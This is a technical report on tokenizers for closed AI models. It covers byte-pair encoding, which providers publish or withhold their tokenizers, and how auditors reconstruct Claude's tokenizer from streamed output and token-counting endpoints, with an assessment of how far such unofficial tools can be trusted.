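# Tokenizer access for auditing closed AI models: unofficial tokenizers, how they are extracted, and how far they can be trusted

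## What is a tokenizer, and which companies withhold theirs?

A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a language model works with. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark, a single symbol or a byte. The tokenizer gives each token a number. The model reads a list of these numbers and produces another, which the tokenizer turns back into text. Companies that sell access to models mostly charge by the token, so the tokenizer also affects what a customer pays.

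Some providers (companies that run models and sell access to them) publish the complete tokenizer as a file that anyone can run. Others offer only a counting endpoint, an online service that returns the number of tokens in a text but not the tokens themselves. An auditor is anyone outside the provider who tests claims about a model, such as a researcher, customer, regulator or contracted evaluator. When a provider has not published a model's tokenizer, auditors often fall back on an unofficial one that somebody has found in a software package or rebuilt from the counts.

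### Why models use tokens

Computers already store text as numbers, but *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025), a written version of a video lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, explains why the existing numberings suit language models poorly. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's writing systems, is a large list to build a model on, with about 150,000 characters, and it keeps changing. UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode text, writes each character as one to four bytes. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the list is very small, but the text becomes very long. A model can take in only a limited number of units at once, and long sequences take a lot of computation to process.

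Tokens are a compromise between characters and whole words. Anthropic's *Tokens*, a lesson for Claude users, splits the sentence "The tokenizer rocks." in three ways. One token per character gives 20 tokens. One token per word, with the full stop separate, gives 4, but then the vocabulary (the fixed list of tokens a tokenizer can produce) needs an entry for every rare word. Allowing pieces of words gives 5, because "tokenizer" becomes "token" and "izer", and the vocabulary can be much smaller.

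OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The ratio can be quite different in other languages. Capital letters and spaces can also change the token, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front can be three different tokens.

Developers cannot replace a model's tokenizer after training, because the model has learned the meanings of specific token numbers. In Anthropic's example, it has learned what token number 4062 means, rather than the word "quick" as a string of letters. The tokenizer is therefore fixed, which is part of what makes it useful to an auditor.

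### Byte-pair encoding by hand

Many current tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair of units in a sample of text. Karpathy and Turgutlu demonstrate it on the eleven-letter sample aaabdaaabac. The starting vocabulary is a, b, c and d.

The first step is to count adjacent pairs. The pair a+a occurs four times, a+b twice, and every other pair once. Some of the a+a pairs overlap, so only two can be joined, which shortens the text from eleven units to nine. The new unit aa goes into the vocabulary. On the second count, aa+a and a+b tie at two each. Karpathy and Turgutlu take a+b, but a real program needs a fixed rule for ties because the choice affects every later step. On the third count, aa+ab is the most common pair, occurring twice.

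| Round | Pair joined | Text afterwards | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | a a a b d a a a b a c | 11 |
| 1 | a + a | aa a b d aa a b a c | 9 |
| 2 | a + b | aa ab d aa ab a c | 7 |
| 3 | aa + ab | aaab d aaab a c | 5 |

Training produces a vocabulary and a merge list. The vocabulary now has seven entries: a, b, c, d, aa, ab and aaab. The merge list records the joins in order: a+a, then a+b, then aa+ab.

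To encode a new word, the tokenizer applies the joins in the order of the list. In "aabad", the first rule joins the two a's at the front, which gives aa, b, a, d. The second rule applies only to an a directly before a b, and the only b now follows aa, so it changes nothing. The third rule changes nothing either, which leaves four tokens.

Now suppose that someone has the right vocabulary but the first two rules in the wrong order. The rule a+b runs first, so "aabad" becomes a, ab, a, d. This segmentation, or way of cutting the string into tokens, differs from the correct one even though the vocabulary is the same. Both have four tokens, so an auditor who saw only the token count for this word could not tell the correct merge list from the wrong one.

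Real tokenizers do the same thing at a larger scale. They usually start from the 256 byte values, so they can encode any text, and then make tens or hundreds of thousands of joins. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Frequent word parts become single tokens. For example, BPE tokenizers often split "encoding" into "encod" and "ing", according to *tiktoken 0.14.0* (Jain, 2026), the package page for OpenAI's open-source tokenizer library tiktoken. Jain puts the average at about four bytes of text per token.

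### What else a tokenizer contains

A working tokenizer needs more than a vocabulary and a merge list. Many tokenizers first normalise the text, rewriting variants of the same character into one form. For example, Unicode allows "é" to be one character or an e followed by a separate accent. Two tokenizers with the same merge list can produce different tokens for accented text if only one of them normalises it. OpenAI's library evidently doesn't change the text first, since Jain describes its encoding as reversible and lossless.

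The splitting rules come next. A pattern cuts the text into pieces, typically at spaces, digits and punctuation, and BPE then joins units only within a piece. Small differences in splitting are easy to miss. *Changelog for tiktoken-1.0.3*, from a port of OpenAI's library to the programming language Haskell, records one. The port's pattern software and OpenAI's differed in whether they treated the ideographic space, a wide blank common in Chinese and Japanese text, as a space. The merge data were right, and a test on English text would have shown no error. The changelog adds that other differences may remain undiscovered.

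Special tokens are entries that stand for no ordinary text, such as a marker for the end of a document. They can change while the rest of the tokenizer stays the same. According to *tiktoken 3.2.0* (2026), a port to the Rust language, the tokenizer of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models has the same merges and splitting pattern as OpenAI's o200k_base. It differs only in its special tokens, with 15 named ones and 1,075 reserved places. *Gemma 3 tokenizer vocabulary, as reviewable text (.spm)* reports that Google's open-weight Gemma 4 kept the merge structure of Gemma 3 but reassigned 6,206 marker numbers, so the two tokenizer files are not interchangeable.

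The last part is the message frame, the extra tokens a provider adds around a user's text to mark turns and roles. It need not be in the tokenizer file. Anthropic's *Token counting*, the documentation for the company's counting endpoint, has a sample request with the instruction "You are a scientist" and the message "Hello, Claude". Together they contain six words and a comma, but the endpoint returns a count of 14 tokens. The response doesn't show how many of those tokens belong to the frame.

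The frame can be far larger than the text when a request includes tools, which are descriptions of functions that the model may call. LiteLLM is a software library that passes requests on to many providers. Its documentation, *Token Counting*, gives the example of a one-line question about the weather in Paris, sent with one tool to a Grok 4.1 model on Microsoft's Azure cloud. LiteLLM estimates 352 tokens when its settings identify the model, because it then arranges the tool description as Grok does and adds a frame size measured earlier. With generic settings, it estimates 54. An auditor who has the exact vocabulary but doesn't know the frame could make an error of that size.

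### Four levels of access

What an auditor can check depends on how much of all this is available. There are four levels, from the most access to the least:

- File and data: the auditor has the tokenizer file and the text that the provider trained it on, and can repeat the training to see whether the same tokenizer comes out.
- File only: the auditor can cut any text into tokens on their own computer and read the whole vocabulary, but has no direct view of the text behind it.
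- Count only: the auditor can send any text to the provider and get a total, usually with the message frame included.
- Bill only: the auditor sees the number of tokens that the provider reports for a request it has already processed.

The last two differ less than they seem to for input text, because a customer with no counting endpoint can send the text as an ordinary request, pay for it, and read the input token count from the usage record. The difference between having the tokenizer file and having only a count is much larger, because a count doesn't show how the text was segmented. Outsiders try to recover the segmentation from counts.

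These levels describe input tokens. Output is harder to check because many models generate hidden reasoning tokens before they answer. OpenAI bills these as output, although the customer does not see them as part of the answer. For hidden tokens, every auditor is at the bill-only level, whatever the provider has published, because the auditor has no text to run the tokenizer on.

### Who publishes what in late 2026

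OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, which it calls encodings, through tiktoken. *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0*, another Rust port, lists cl100k_base for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and o200k_base for GPT-4o, the o-series reasoning models and the GPT-5 series. OpenAI also has an endpoint that counts the tokens in complete requests, including images, files and tools. OpenAI describes the result as the exact count the model will receive. It recommends tiktoken only for plain text, because message structure and tools add tokens that are hard to count locally.

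It is less clear which tokenizer GPT-6 uses. OpenAI's sample code for the counting endpoint uses GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers can get token counts for it, but the list in *tiktoken-rs 0.11.0* ends with the GPT-5 series. OpenAI may well have kept o200k_base, but until it confirms this, an auditor who applies that encoding to GPT-6 is using an unofficial tokenizer and should compare the results with the endpoint's counts.

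Google's token-counting service returns a total, but Google Cloud's *List and count tokens* also documents a call that returns the tokens in a text prompt with their ID numbers. The same page describes a local tokenizer in Google's software kit that does this on the user's own machine, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the example. The kit's source code (Google, 2025) shows that for Gemini 2.0, Gemini 2.5 and the preview of Gemini 3 Pro, the local tokenizer downloads Gemma 3's public tokenizer file and checks its hash against an expected value. At least in Google's own software, these closed models therefore use the same tokenizer file as Gemma 3, an open-weight model.

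Google's *Class LocalTokenizer* describes the local tokenizer as experimental and text-only. It also warns that support for future Gemini versions depends on the open-source tokenizers, so an auditor has to check again with each new model, including Gemini 4. The examples in Google Cloud's documentation are also unreliable. For the same sentence and model, they show the same eleven tokens with one set of token IDs for the online call and another for the local tokenizer. One set is probably left over from an older model.

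Anthropic is the main provider that withholds its tokenizer. It published one for Claude 1 and Claude 2 but none for Claude 3 or later models. Its token-counting endpoint is free and accepts the same input as a normal request, with a few exceptions, but returns only the total number of tokens. Anthropic has changed tokenizers again since Claude 3, so the published one would be a poor guide to current models even if the Claude 3 tokenizer had resembled it. According to Anthropic, the tokenizer it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 produces roughly 30 percent more tokens for the same prompt than earlier models did, and the Fable and Mythos models use it too.

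A May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Token counting* called the total an estimate that may differ slightly from the actual number of input tokens, and said it may include tokens that Anthropic adds for its own purposes and does not bill. An auditor of Claude therefore gets a number close to the billed one but cannot explain a small discrepancy.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, routinely publish the tokenizer because the model is useless without it. *tiktoken 3.5.0* includes the tokenizers of Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek V3, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Mistral, as well as OpenAI's. Companies that host such models for others often have no token-counting endpoint; LiteLLM lists Groq, Together AI and Fireworks AI among them. This matters little when the tokenizer is public, although the host's message frame may still be unknown.

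Far fewer developers also release the tokenizer's training text. The research group EleutherAI, for example, trained the tokenizer of its 2022 model GPT-NeoX-20B on the Pile, a text collection it had released itself.

LiteLLM reports that Amazon's Nova models have no token-counting service and falls back on a generic local count for them. A customer who wants the actual count therefore appears to have only the usage figure.

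| Provider and models | What is available | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI: GPT-NeoX-20B | Tokenizer file and its training text | File and data |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral: open-weight models | Tokenizer file | File only |
| OpenAI: models up to the GPT-5 series | Tokenizer file, counting endpoint | File only |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 series | Counting endpoint; encoding not confirmed | Count only, possibly file |
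| Google: Gemini 2.0 to 3.5 Flash | Local tokenizer, token lists, counting endpoint | File only |
| Anthropic: Claude 1 and 2 | Tokenizer file | File only |
| Anthropic: Claude 3 and later | Counting endpoint | Count only |
| Amazon: Nova | Usage figure | Bill only |

Four audit tasks depend on the tokenizer:

- Comparing models: a price or a score per token means something different for each tokenizer, and the differences vary by language.
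- Checking bills: a customer who wants to verify a charge has to count the tokens independently.
- Inferring training data: the merge list reflects which character sequences were frequent in the text that the tokenizer learned from.
- Identifying a model: token counts can help to show whether a service runs the model it advertises.

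## How do outsiders obtain a tokenizer that a company withholds?

Almost all the published work on withheld tokenizers concerns Claude. Outsiders first used tokenizer files that Anthropic had published for older models. Later, they read tokens from the way Claude's answers arrived over the network. Current tools use Anthropic's token-counting endpoint. The most accurate of them reproduces nearly all the token counts its developer has recorded, but this doesn't establish where Claude's tokenizer splits the text.

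### Files from older models

Anthropic's official JavaScript package for counting tokens, @anthropic-ai/tokenizer, contains the tokenizer of Claude 1 and 2. On the package's GitHub page, Anthropic warns that the algorithm is "no longer accurate" as of Claude 3 and suggests relying on the usage figures returned with each response. Developers who install the package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, may never see this warning. The npm page had no such warning in April 2024, and neither did the copy of its text on Pkg Stats' *@anthropic-ai/tokenizer* two years later. By April 2026 the latest version was almost three years old, yet ecosyste.ms' *@anthropic-ai/tokenizer* showed 721,390 downloads in a month. Automatic builds probably account for many of these, so the figure is a poor guide to how many people rely on the counts.

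The same tokenizer came with Anthropic's software kit for Python. Xenova posted a copy, *claude-tokenizer*, on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and related files. In the thread *Is this for claude 3?*, krrish-litellm asked whether it was valid for Claude 3. Xenova replied that it should be, because the Python kit still used it and the kit's examples already mentioned Claude 3, but added that confirmation from Anthropic would be nice. A later reply said the file was probably not applicable and linked to a passage in the kit's code.

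Other tools and copies used the Claude name without specifying which Claude model. In *The Tokenizer Playground* (2024), the programmer Simon Willison recommended a web page that offered a "Claude" tokenizer alongside those of Llama, Mistral and Grok-1. pszemraj's *claude tokenizer* adapted Xenova's file for a different kind of language model. A further version, pszemraj's *claude-tokenizer-forT5*, has the tag "claude3".

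The models' behaviour, as well as Anthropic's warning, is evidence that the tag is wrong. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) studied under-trained tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but hardly ever occurred in its training text. A model often cannot repeat such a token because it has learned so little about it. The researchers searched the old Claude file for likely cases, mainly long tokens that form part of even longer ones, and tested them on Claude. Some caused problems for Claude 2.1, but none affected the Claude 3 models. Better training could in principle have removed the problem without a new tokenizer, but the remarks in Anthropic's code also pointed to a new one.

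The old file also splits numbers differently from later Claude models, which appear to put digits in groups of up to three. *Tokenization counts* (2024), a study of how tokenizers affect arithmetic, found that the old 65,000-token vocabulary had single tokens for some three-digit numbers but not others, with no evident system. A researcher who used the old file to study arithmetic in the later models would have the wrong tokens for nearly every long number.

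Some developers have patched the old file so that its counts come closer to the real ones. Schoemaker (2026), in *Anthropic Never Released Their Tokenizer. Here's What We Found Testing the Alternatives*, tested a patched copy against the counting endpoint for Claude Haiku 4.5. The patches split emoji into several tokens, added some missing Chinese and Japanese characters, and removed tokens such as "aaaa" that the newer tokenizer doesn't seem to have. They cut the average error on 25 texts from 12.5 to 5.7 percent. Schoemaker then tried the patched copy on 120 texts that included many symbols, numbers, emoji and Arabic passages. The average error was 9.4 percent, and the count was exactly right for only 11 of the 114 texts long enough to score. For Arabic, the error averaged 26 percent. The old vocabulary has too few Arabic tokens, a problem Schoemaker considers impossible to fix without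 the real tokenizer.

A tokenizer from a related open-weight model, such as Gemma 3's for Gemini, is a better starting point than one from an older closed model. *Fishing for Magikarp* describes a similar case at Mistral, which released the tokenizers of its open models but did not consistently document those of its closed flagship models. When given repetition prompts, the closed "large" model occasionally produced special tokens, including a marker for tool calls. Mistral's open 8x22B model has the same special tokens, so the two models probably share a tokenizer, although special tokens can match when the rest of the vocabulary does not.

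### Reading tokens from the stream

Providers usually send a chatbot's answer in small chunks while the model is still writing it. Soon after Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, Rando and Tramèr reported in *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer* that each chunk of Claude's output seemed to be one token. They asked Claude to repeat a text and recorded the chunks. In their example, "Security by obscurity is not a good idea." arrived in ten chunks: "Security", " by", " obsc", "urity", " is", " not", " a", " good", " idea" and the full stop.

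The chunks might have been whole words or some arbitrary unit, so Rando and Tramèr made three checks:

- They asked for the string "asdfasdfasdf", which has no spaces and which OpenAI's tokenizer splits into several tokens. It arrived in small pieces, so the chunks were not simply words.
- They limited the length of the answer, a setting that Anthropic measures in tokens. With a limit of one token Claude wrote "as", and with a limit of two it wrote "asdf", which matched the first two chunks.
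- They compared the number of chunks with the token usage that Anthropic reported. Usage was always three higher, for example 13 for the ten-chunk sentence. They suggested that the extra tokens might mark the start and end of the text.

The second check is the most convincing because it depends on Anthropic's own token count rather than on how the server divides its messages.

Claude doesn't always copy a text correctly, so Rando and Tramèr's program compared the joined chunks with the original and flagged any difference. They also knew that their prompt failed on text ending in spaces or line breaks, and that the server sent a line break together with whatever followed it. For example, a line break followed by the digit 1 arrived as one chunk, although experiments with the length limit suggested it was two tokens. The program was expensive to use on long texts because Claude had to write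 out every word. Rando and Tramèr invited users to send in the tokens they found to build a shared vocabulary.

These checks show only how Claude split the text when writing it, which may differ from how its tokenizer would split the same text as input. A tokenizer follows fixed rules, but a model can spell the same word with different tokens, for instance by choosing two short tokens where the tokenizer would use one long one. The two probably agree for most ordinary text. Rando and Tramèr claimed only that their result was very likely a close approximation.

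Streaming extraction needed Anthropic to keep sending one token per chunk, which the company seems to have stopped doing. In April 2026, robkop wrote in *Actual Claude Tokenizer* (2026) of the method's "fate" as a thing of the past. robkop also wrote this way about a method that used prefill, which lets a customer write the beginning of Claude's answer and have the model continue it. robkop expected Anthropic to close off newer methods too.

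robkop gave no reason for the change, but privacy is a plausible one. When a server sends one token at a time, the size of each encrypted message gives away the length of the token inside. *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) describes how an eavesdropper could exploit this to work out what an AI assistant was writing. A provider that sends several tokens together makes the attack harder and stops outsiders from reading off the tokenizer at the same time. The authors of that paper also remarked that major vendors do not keep their tokenizers secret. It came out in the same month as Claude 3.

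### From yes-or-no answers to exact counts

Outsiders can find a vocabulary even if the provider never reports a token count. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) did this for GPT-2 using only the model's answers. The method relies on the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. The researchers wrote that their favourite colour was red, added a long stretch of padding, and had the model complete the sentence "My favorite color is". If the padding was too long, the first sentence no longer fitted in the window, so the colour was missing from the model's input.

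The padding was the string under test, repeated enough times to fill three-quarters of the window if it was a single token, or 750 times in a window of 1,000 tokens. If the string was really two tokens, the padding took up 1,500 tokens and pushed out the colour, so an answer of "red" meant that the string was in the vocabulary. The researchers began with single bytes, tested every pair, added those that passed to the set, and tested pairs again. This works because BPE makes every longer token by joining two smaller ones. The method recovered the whole GPT-2 vocabulary but took 819,869,857 queries, which is impractical on a commercial service that charges for each one.

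A reported token count is far more informative. According to *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter*, the AI researcher Sander Land probed Claude's tokenizer in 2024 using the usage data returned with ordinary paid requests, and found about 22,000 tokens. Anthropic then released its counting endpoint around the end of October 2024. The endpoint limited how fast anyone could send requests (Willison, 2024, *Claude Token Counter*). It accepts the name of any Claude model, so anyone can compare counts for the same text across models (Willison, 2026, *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*).

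To find out whether a string is a single token, an outsider now needs one request and a subtraction.

### Subtracting the message frame

The total from the endpoint includes the message frame, so the first job is to find out how large the frame is. Three measurements for Claude Opus 4.7 show how this works:

| Text | Total | Total minus 11 |
|---|---|---|
| the | 12 | 1 |
| hello, world | 15 | 4 |
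| the letter x, 80,000 times | 80,011 | 80,000 |

The first two totals are from Land's program *ctok*, which lists 12 as a measured count for "the" and calculates 15 for "hello, world". The third is from *New Claude tokenizer notes* (2026), a short document from the week Anthropic released the model.

The frame can be at most 11 tokens, because "the" must have at least one token of its own. In theory, the frame could be smaller. If it were 10 tokens, "the" would have two, "hello, world" five, and the row of x's 80,001, each one more than the text seems to need. But a token that comes with every message is in practice part of the frame, so a frame of 11 fits all three texts.

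The long row of x's is useful because the frame hardly affects its token count. 80,000 letters produced roughly 80,000 tokens, so each x is a separate token. According to the same notes, the older Claude tokenizer grouped them as "xxxx", so it would have needed only about 20,000 tokens. The frame matters much more for short texts. It was 7 tokens for earlier Claude models, and subtracting 7 from the Opus 4.7 total would wrongly suggest that "the" was five tokens.

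According to Land, the frame was 7 tokens from Claude 3 to Opus 4.6, 11 for Opus 4.7, and 6 for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5. "hello, world" therefore totals 10 tokens in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, although the text itself takes three tokens in the older model and four in the newer one. Comparing only the totals would miss the change of tokenizer.

Even for a single model, subtracting a constant can go wrong. The developer of ctoc, a program from February 2026 that estimates Claude token counts without going online, discovered this only after testing many thousands of strings. ctoc's developer used Claude Sonnet 4, found that the message "a" had a total of 8, and took the frame to be 7. *Reverse-Engineering an Offline Estimator for Anthropic's Token Counter* describes three errors that followed:

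- The frame depends on the first character. A message that is one letter has a total of 8, but one digit has a total of 9. With 7 as the frame for everything, every token that began with a digit looked like two. The developer had wrongly rejected 1,006 tokens, nearly all of them three-digit numbers.
- The endpoint drops line breaks at the end of a message, so "a" has the same total with or without one. This made 683 strings that ended in a line break look like single tokens when they were two or more.
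- The endpoint also removes control characters, which are invisible codes left over from early computing. Another 311 false tokens got into the vocabulary this way.

Schoemaker found the first problem independently on Haiku 4.5, where "Hi1" has a total of 9 tokens but "1Hi" has 10. Schoemaker attributes the difference to the last token of the frame, which can merge with some characters but not others. An arrow symbol behaves like a letter and a copyright sign behaves like a digit, so the rule doesn't depend only on whether a character is a letter.

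ctoc's developer solved all three problems by putting the section sign, §, on both sides of the text. The total for "§§" is the new baseline, and the token count is the total for "§text§" minus that baseline. The message now always starts with the same character, and a line break in the text is no longer at the end. In a test on 1,000 randomly chosen tokens, the method was right at least 99.8 percent of the time.

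The method depends on § never merging with the characters next to it. That seems safe for letters and digits, but Schoemaker suspects that Claude's tokenizer can merge the last byte of one symbol with the first byte of the next, which would make the method less reliable for symbols. Schoemaker had earlier tried putting "Hi. " in front of every text. This removed the problem with digits but caused a new error of one token, because the space at the end merged with the following word. An auditor who uses a marker should therefore check whether a second marker gives the same counts.

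### Testing other models' tokens

Once outsiders can reliably test one string, they have to decide which strings to test. Searching alphabetically would be hopeless, and shortening or lengthening a string step by step doesn't lead directly to a token either. For example, "hel" is two tokens for Sonnet 4, but "hell" is one.

ctoc's developer had the most success with tokens from other companies' vocabularies. Tokenizers trained on similar text end up with many of the same tokens, so OpenAI's published lists are good guesses for Claude's. About 46 percent of the candidates from cl100k_base, the GPT-4 tokenizer, were also single tokens for Claude, and these made up some 29,000 finds. Later lists gave less, partly because the common tokens were already in hand. The developer then took candidates from 11 multilingual tokenizers and began with those that appeared in the most of them. Of the first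 1,000, 74 percent were Claude tokens. By the 20,000th candidate the success rate had fallen to about 2 percent.

The rest needed more specific searches. The developer tested runs of punctuation up to 99 characters long and found single tokens for as many as 64 repeats, though not for every length. For example, runs of one to eight equals signs are single tokens, except for runs of five or seven, which take two. Every run of 1 to 16 spaces is also a single token, which matters a lot for code because programmers indent lines with spaces.

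ctoc's developer checked 276,640 candidates at five to seven a second and found 36,495 tokens. About 93 percent came from other models' vocabularies, so the list is a biased sample of Claude's vocabulary, though still useful for estimating token counts. The method would rarely find any tokens that only Claude's tokenizer learned from unusual phrases in Anthropic's training text, which are the ones that would interest someone studying that text. The list also covers languages other than English poorly. It has only 3,156 tokens with non-ASCII characters, and the developer had checked about 28,000 of the 392,000 candidates with such characters.

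ctoc has no merge list. It starts at the beginning of a text, takes the longest token in its vocabulary that fits, and repeats this to the end. In the developer's tests, the endpoint's count was 99 percent of ctoc's for five samples of English prose, 96 percent for ctoc's own Python code, and 95 percent for code and documents from another project. So ctoc counts slightly too many tokens. These are small samples, and two of the three test sets are mostly the developer's kind of material, so the figures say little about, say, a contract in Thai.

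The developer also traced the source of the remaining error. For one file, the endpoint counted 2,331 tokens and ctoc counted 2,409. A slower program that searched for the fewest tokens possible with ctoc's vocabulary still needed 2,406. If ctoc had all of Claude's tokens, this minimum could not exceed Claude's own count, because Claude's way of splitting the text would be among the options. Therefore, either ctoc's vocabulary is incomplete or Claude's tokenizer first processes the text in a way that ctoc doesn't.

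ctoc's mistakes suggest that both are true. Words in capitals were among the worst. Claude's tokenizer needs two tokens for "STRATEGY", whereas ctoc often had to break such words into single letters.

### ctok and the cheapest way to cut a text

In *ctok*, Land explains the capitals by assuming that Claude's tokenizer rewrites the text before splitting it into tokens. The package reached version 1.4.0 in November 2026. Land describes the research behind it in the essay *On the biology of Claude's tokenizer*.

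ctok first normalises the text, then adds markers for the start and end of each word and for capital letters. A word in capitals becomes a lower-case word with a marker indicating that it should be capitalised, so "STRATEGY" could be two tokens, the marker and "strategy". Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, mentioned a "Caps Lock" token in 2025, so at least this part of Land's account has some official support.

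Take "hello, world" again, with ‹ for the start of a word and › for the end. ctok rewrites it as ‹hello›,›‹world› and cuts it into these tokens:

| Models | Tokens | Text | Frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 to Opus 4.6 | ‹hello› + ,› + ‹world› | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 | ‹h + ello› + ,› + ‹world› | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The space disappears because the markers already show where one word ends and the next begins. In ctoc, by contrast, half of all tokens begin with a space, and "world" and " world" need separate entries. In ctok, the word has the same form at the start of a message as after a space.

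ctok then looks for the cheapest way to cover the rewritten text with pieces from its vocabulary. Let C(i) be the smallest number of tokens that covers the first i symbols, with C(0) = 0. For each later position, the program looks at every piece that could end there, takes the value of C at the point where that piece begins, and adds one. The lowest result is C(i). When it reaches the end of the text, it has the token count and only needs to add the frame. Characters that aren't in the vocabulary cost extra because ctok has to spell them out in bytes.

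BPE can split a text into more tokens than necessary, because an early join may block a better one later. If Claude's tokenizer were ordinary BPE, its count would sometimes be higher than the fewest tokens needed for the text. Land reports no such case in the 2,276,929 texts measured for the older tokenizer or the 2,328,425 measured for the newer one. This suggests that Anthropic's tokenizer looks for the split with the fewest tokens, or does something very close to it, so there may be no merge list to recover. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Land used many of the same texts to decide which pieces belonged in the vocabulary and might have left out pieces that produced counts below Claude's.

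Land found 48,813 vocabulary pieces for Claude 3 to Opus 4.6 and 15,283 for Opus 4.7 onward. Every piece except a few structural markers comes with a "witness", a measurement in which that piece counted as one token. Other people can repeat these measurements with the endpoint instead of trusting the list. A smaller vocabulary would fit the higher token counts that Anthropic announced for Opus 4.7, but the real vocabulary may be larger than the 15,283 pieces Land found.

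Land tested ctok on several collections of text and says which ones helped choose the pieces. The others were held out, so the program had no chance to fit them.

| Texts | Held out? | Exact: Claude 3 to Opus 4.6 | Exact: Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish: 962,054 texts in 350 languages | No | 962,053 | 962,054 |
| Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 501 languages | No, since August 2026 | 501 | 501 |
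| Rosetta Code, main sample: 1,741 documents | No | 1,741 | 1,741 |
| Rosetta Code, separate sample: 250 documents | Yes | 250 | 250 |
| MultiPL-E: 22 programming languages | Yes | 22 | 22 |

This result is much better than those for ctoc or the patched Claude 2 file, but the held-out evidence is only 272 texts, all from collections about programming. Even with no errors in those texts, the true error rate for similar material could still be about 1 percent. There is no held-out test for ordinary prose in any language. The Universal Declaration would have been a good one if Land hadn't later used it to find more pieces.

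The other rows are still useful evidence, because a list of 15,283 pieces cannot simply store 962,054 different totals. The general method must therefore be close to right for the languages in Goldfish, but the rows don't show how often ctok would meet a word whose piece nobody has found yet. An auditor with texts in, for example, medical Hungarian could send a few hundred of them to the free endpoint and compare its totals with ctok's.

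ctok also has known gaps for recent models. Opus 5 doesn't count spaces at the end of a message, and Opus 5.5 counts two more tokens than Opus 5. Land has left out both. Land believes that only Opus 5 ignores the spaces, but Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, measured the same thing on Fable 5.1 in September 2026. A space after "I ate" added one token on Haiku 4.5 and none on Fable 5.1.

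Different tools can produce good token counts from contradictory assumptions. Schoemaker's patched tokenizer uses a form of normalisation that turns the trademark sign ™ into the letters TM, while Land's uses a milder form that leaves it unchanged. Both developers chose the form that seemed to fit the counts, but they cannot both be right about the same models. Land's tokenizer has passed far more tests, but token counts are only indirect evidence of normalisation, which happens before the tokens are counted.

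### Can counts show where the cuts are?

Land says that ctok reconstructs token counts, and that the tokens it displays are only one possible split that gives those counts. Some projects need the actual token boundaries. Desyatirikov, for example, was looking for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that Anthropic adds to Claude's writing. The pattern in each word depends on the tokens before it, so the test required a known number of tokens in front of each word.

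Desyatirikov added a 40-digit number to the words "I ate", one digit at a time, and recorded the total token count at each step. The count rose at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on to the fortieth. This pattern fits grouping digits in threes from the left, so that 12345 becomes 123 and 45, or from the right, as ctok does, so that it becomes 12 and 345. The two rules need the same number of tokens for a number of any length. Grouping from the left is the natural reading of how Claude's tokenizer works, but Desyatirikov acknowledges that the measurements cannot rule out cuts that move as the number grows, which happens when digits are grouped from the right because each new digit shifts every cut.

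ctoc's developer proposed a test for cuts that seems to get around this. Split the text at some point and count both parts separately. If the two counts add up to the count for the whole text, the developer argues, there must be a cut at that point, and if they don't, there isn't.

The test fails for 12345. Splitting it into 12 and 345 gives two one-token pieces, matching the total of two, but so does splitting it into 123 and 45. A number with two tokens has only one cut, so one of these results must be wrong. If Land is right about word markers, the test can also miss real cuts. In ctok's version of Opus 4.8, "hello" has a cut after the h. But if an auditor sends "h" and "ello" as separate messages, each becomes a complete word with its own start and end markers, so the endpoint counts different pieces. These errors have little effect on ctoc's vocabulary, because the developer got very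 few tokens from this test.

robkop, who publishes code on GitHub as R0bk, says that an online tool called claude-tokenizer does show the real cuts, including hidden tokens. robkop built it for research on the inner workings of models and released it in April 2026, a few days after Opus 4.7, when several other "Claude tokenizers" had appeared that only displayed a total from the endpoint. The announcement doesn't explain the method but does say that the cost grows with the square of the length of the text, and that shortcuts for longer texts would make the result unreliable.

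Testing every possible split would take about that much. A 1,000-character text can be split in 999 places, and each test sends all 1,000 characters again in two parts, for a total of almost a million characters. If the tool works this way, it has the same problems with numbers and words as ctoc's test, but it may avoid them if it uses other information from Claude. robkop asked users to report anything that looked wrong but published no accuracy figures with the announcement.

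Nobody outside Anthropic knows the correct token boundaries for Claude 3 or later, so the boundaries the tool finds are hard to check directly. A method that uses only counts could first be tested on OpenAI's models up to GPT-5, which have both a counting endpoint and a published tokenizer. This would reveal mistakes immediately, but success would be weaker evidence that the method works on Claude. OpenAI's tokenizers don't rewrite words with markers as Claude's appears to, and the markers make the boundaries inside Claude's words so hard to find.

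## When can a study rely on an unofficial tokenizer?

A study that needs only token totals can use an unofficial tokenizer if somebody has tested it on the same model and on similar text. If the study depends on where tokens begin and end, no unofficial tokenizer for a current Claude model is good enough, because nobody outside Anthropic can check the boundaries. Many mistakes are more basic, such as using a file that belongs to an older model or trusting an overall accuracy figure when errors are large in some languages.

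### Qtok's comparison of closed models

In *Qtok*, Chelombitko, Safronov and Komissarov (2024) presented a tool for measuring how well tokenizers cover different languages. They started with the models on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and excluded the 52 proprietary models among the 145 in their table. They also took tokenizers only from official repositories, because users might have altered the copies they posted. This left 58 models, which shared 13 distinct tokenizers.

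The closed models were among the most popular, though, so Chelombitko and colleagues also examined community files for GPT-4o, Grok and Claude. They report "no statistically significant deviations" but don't name a statistical test or give any figures for the three files. In their discussion, they call such files unreliable because people often extract them from other tools.

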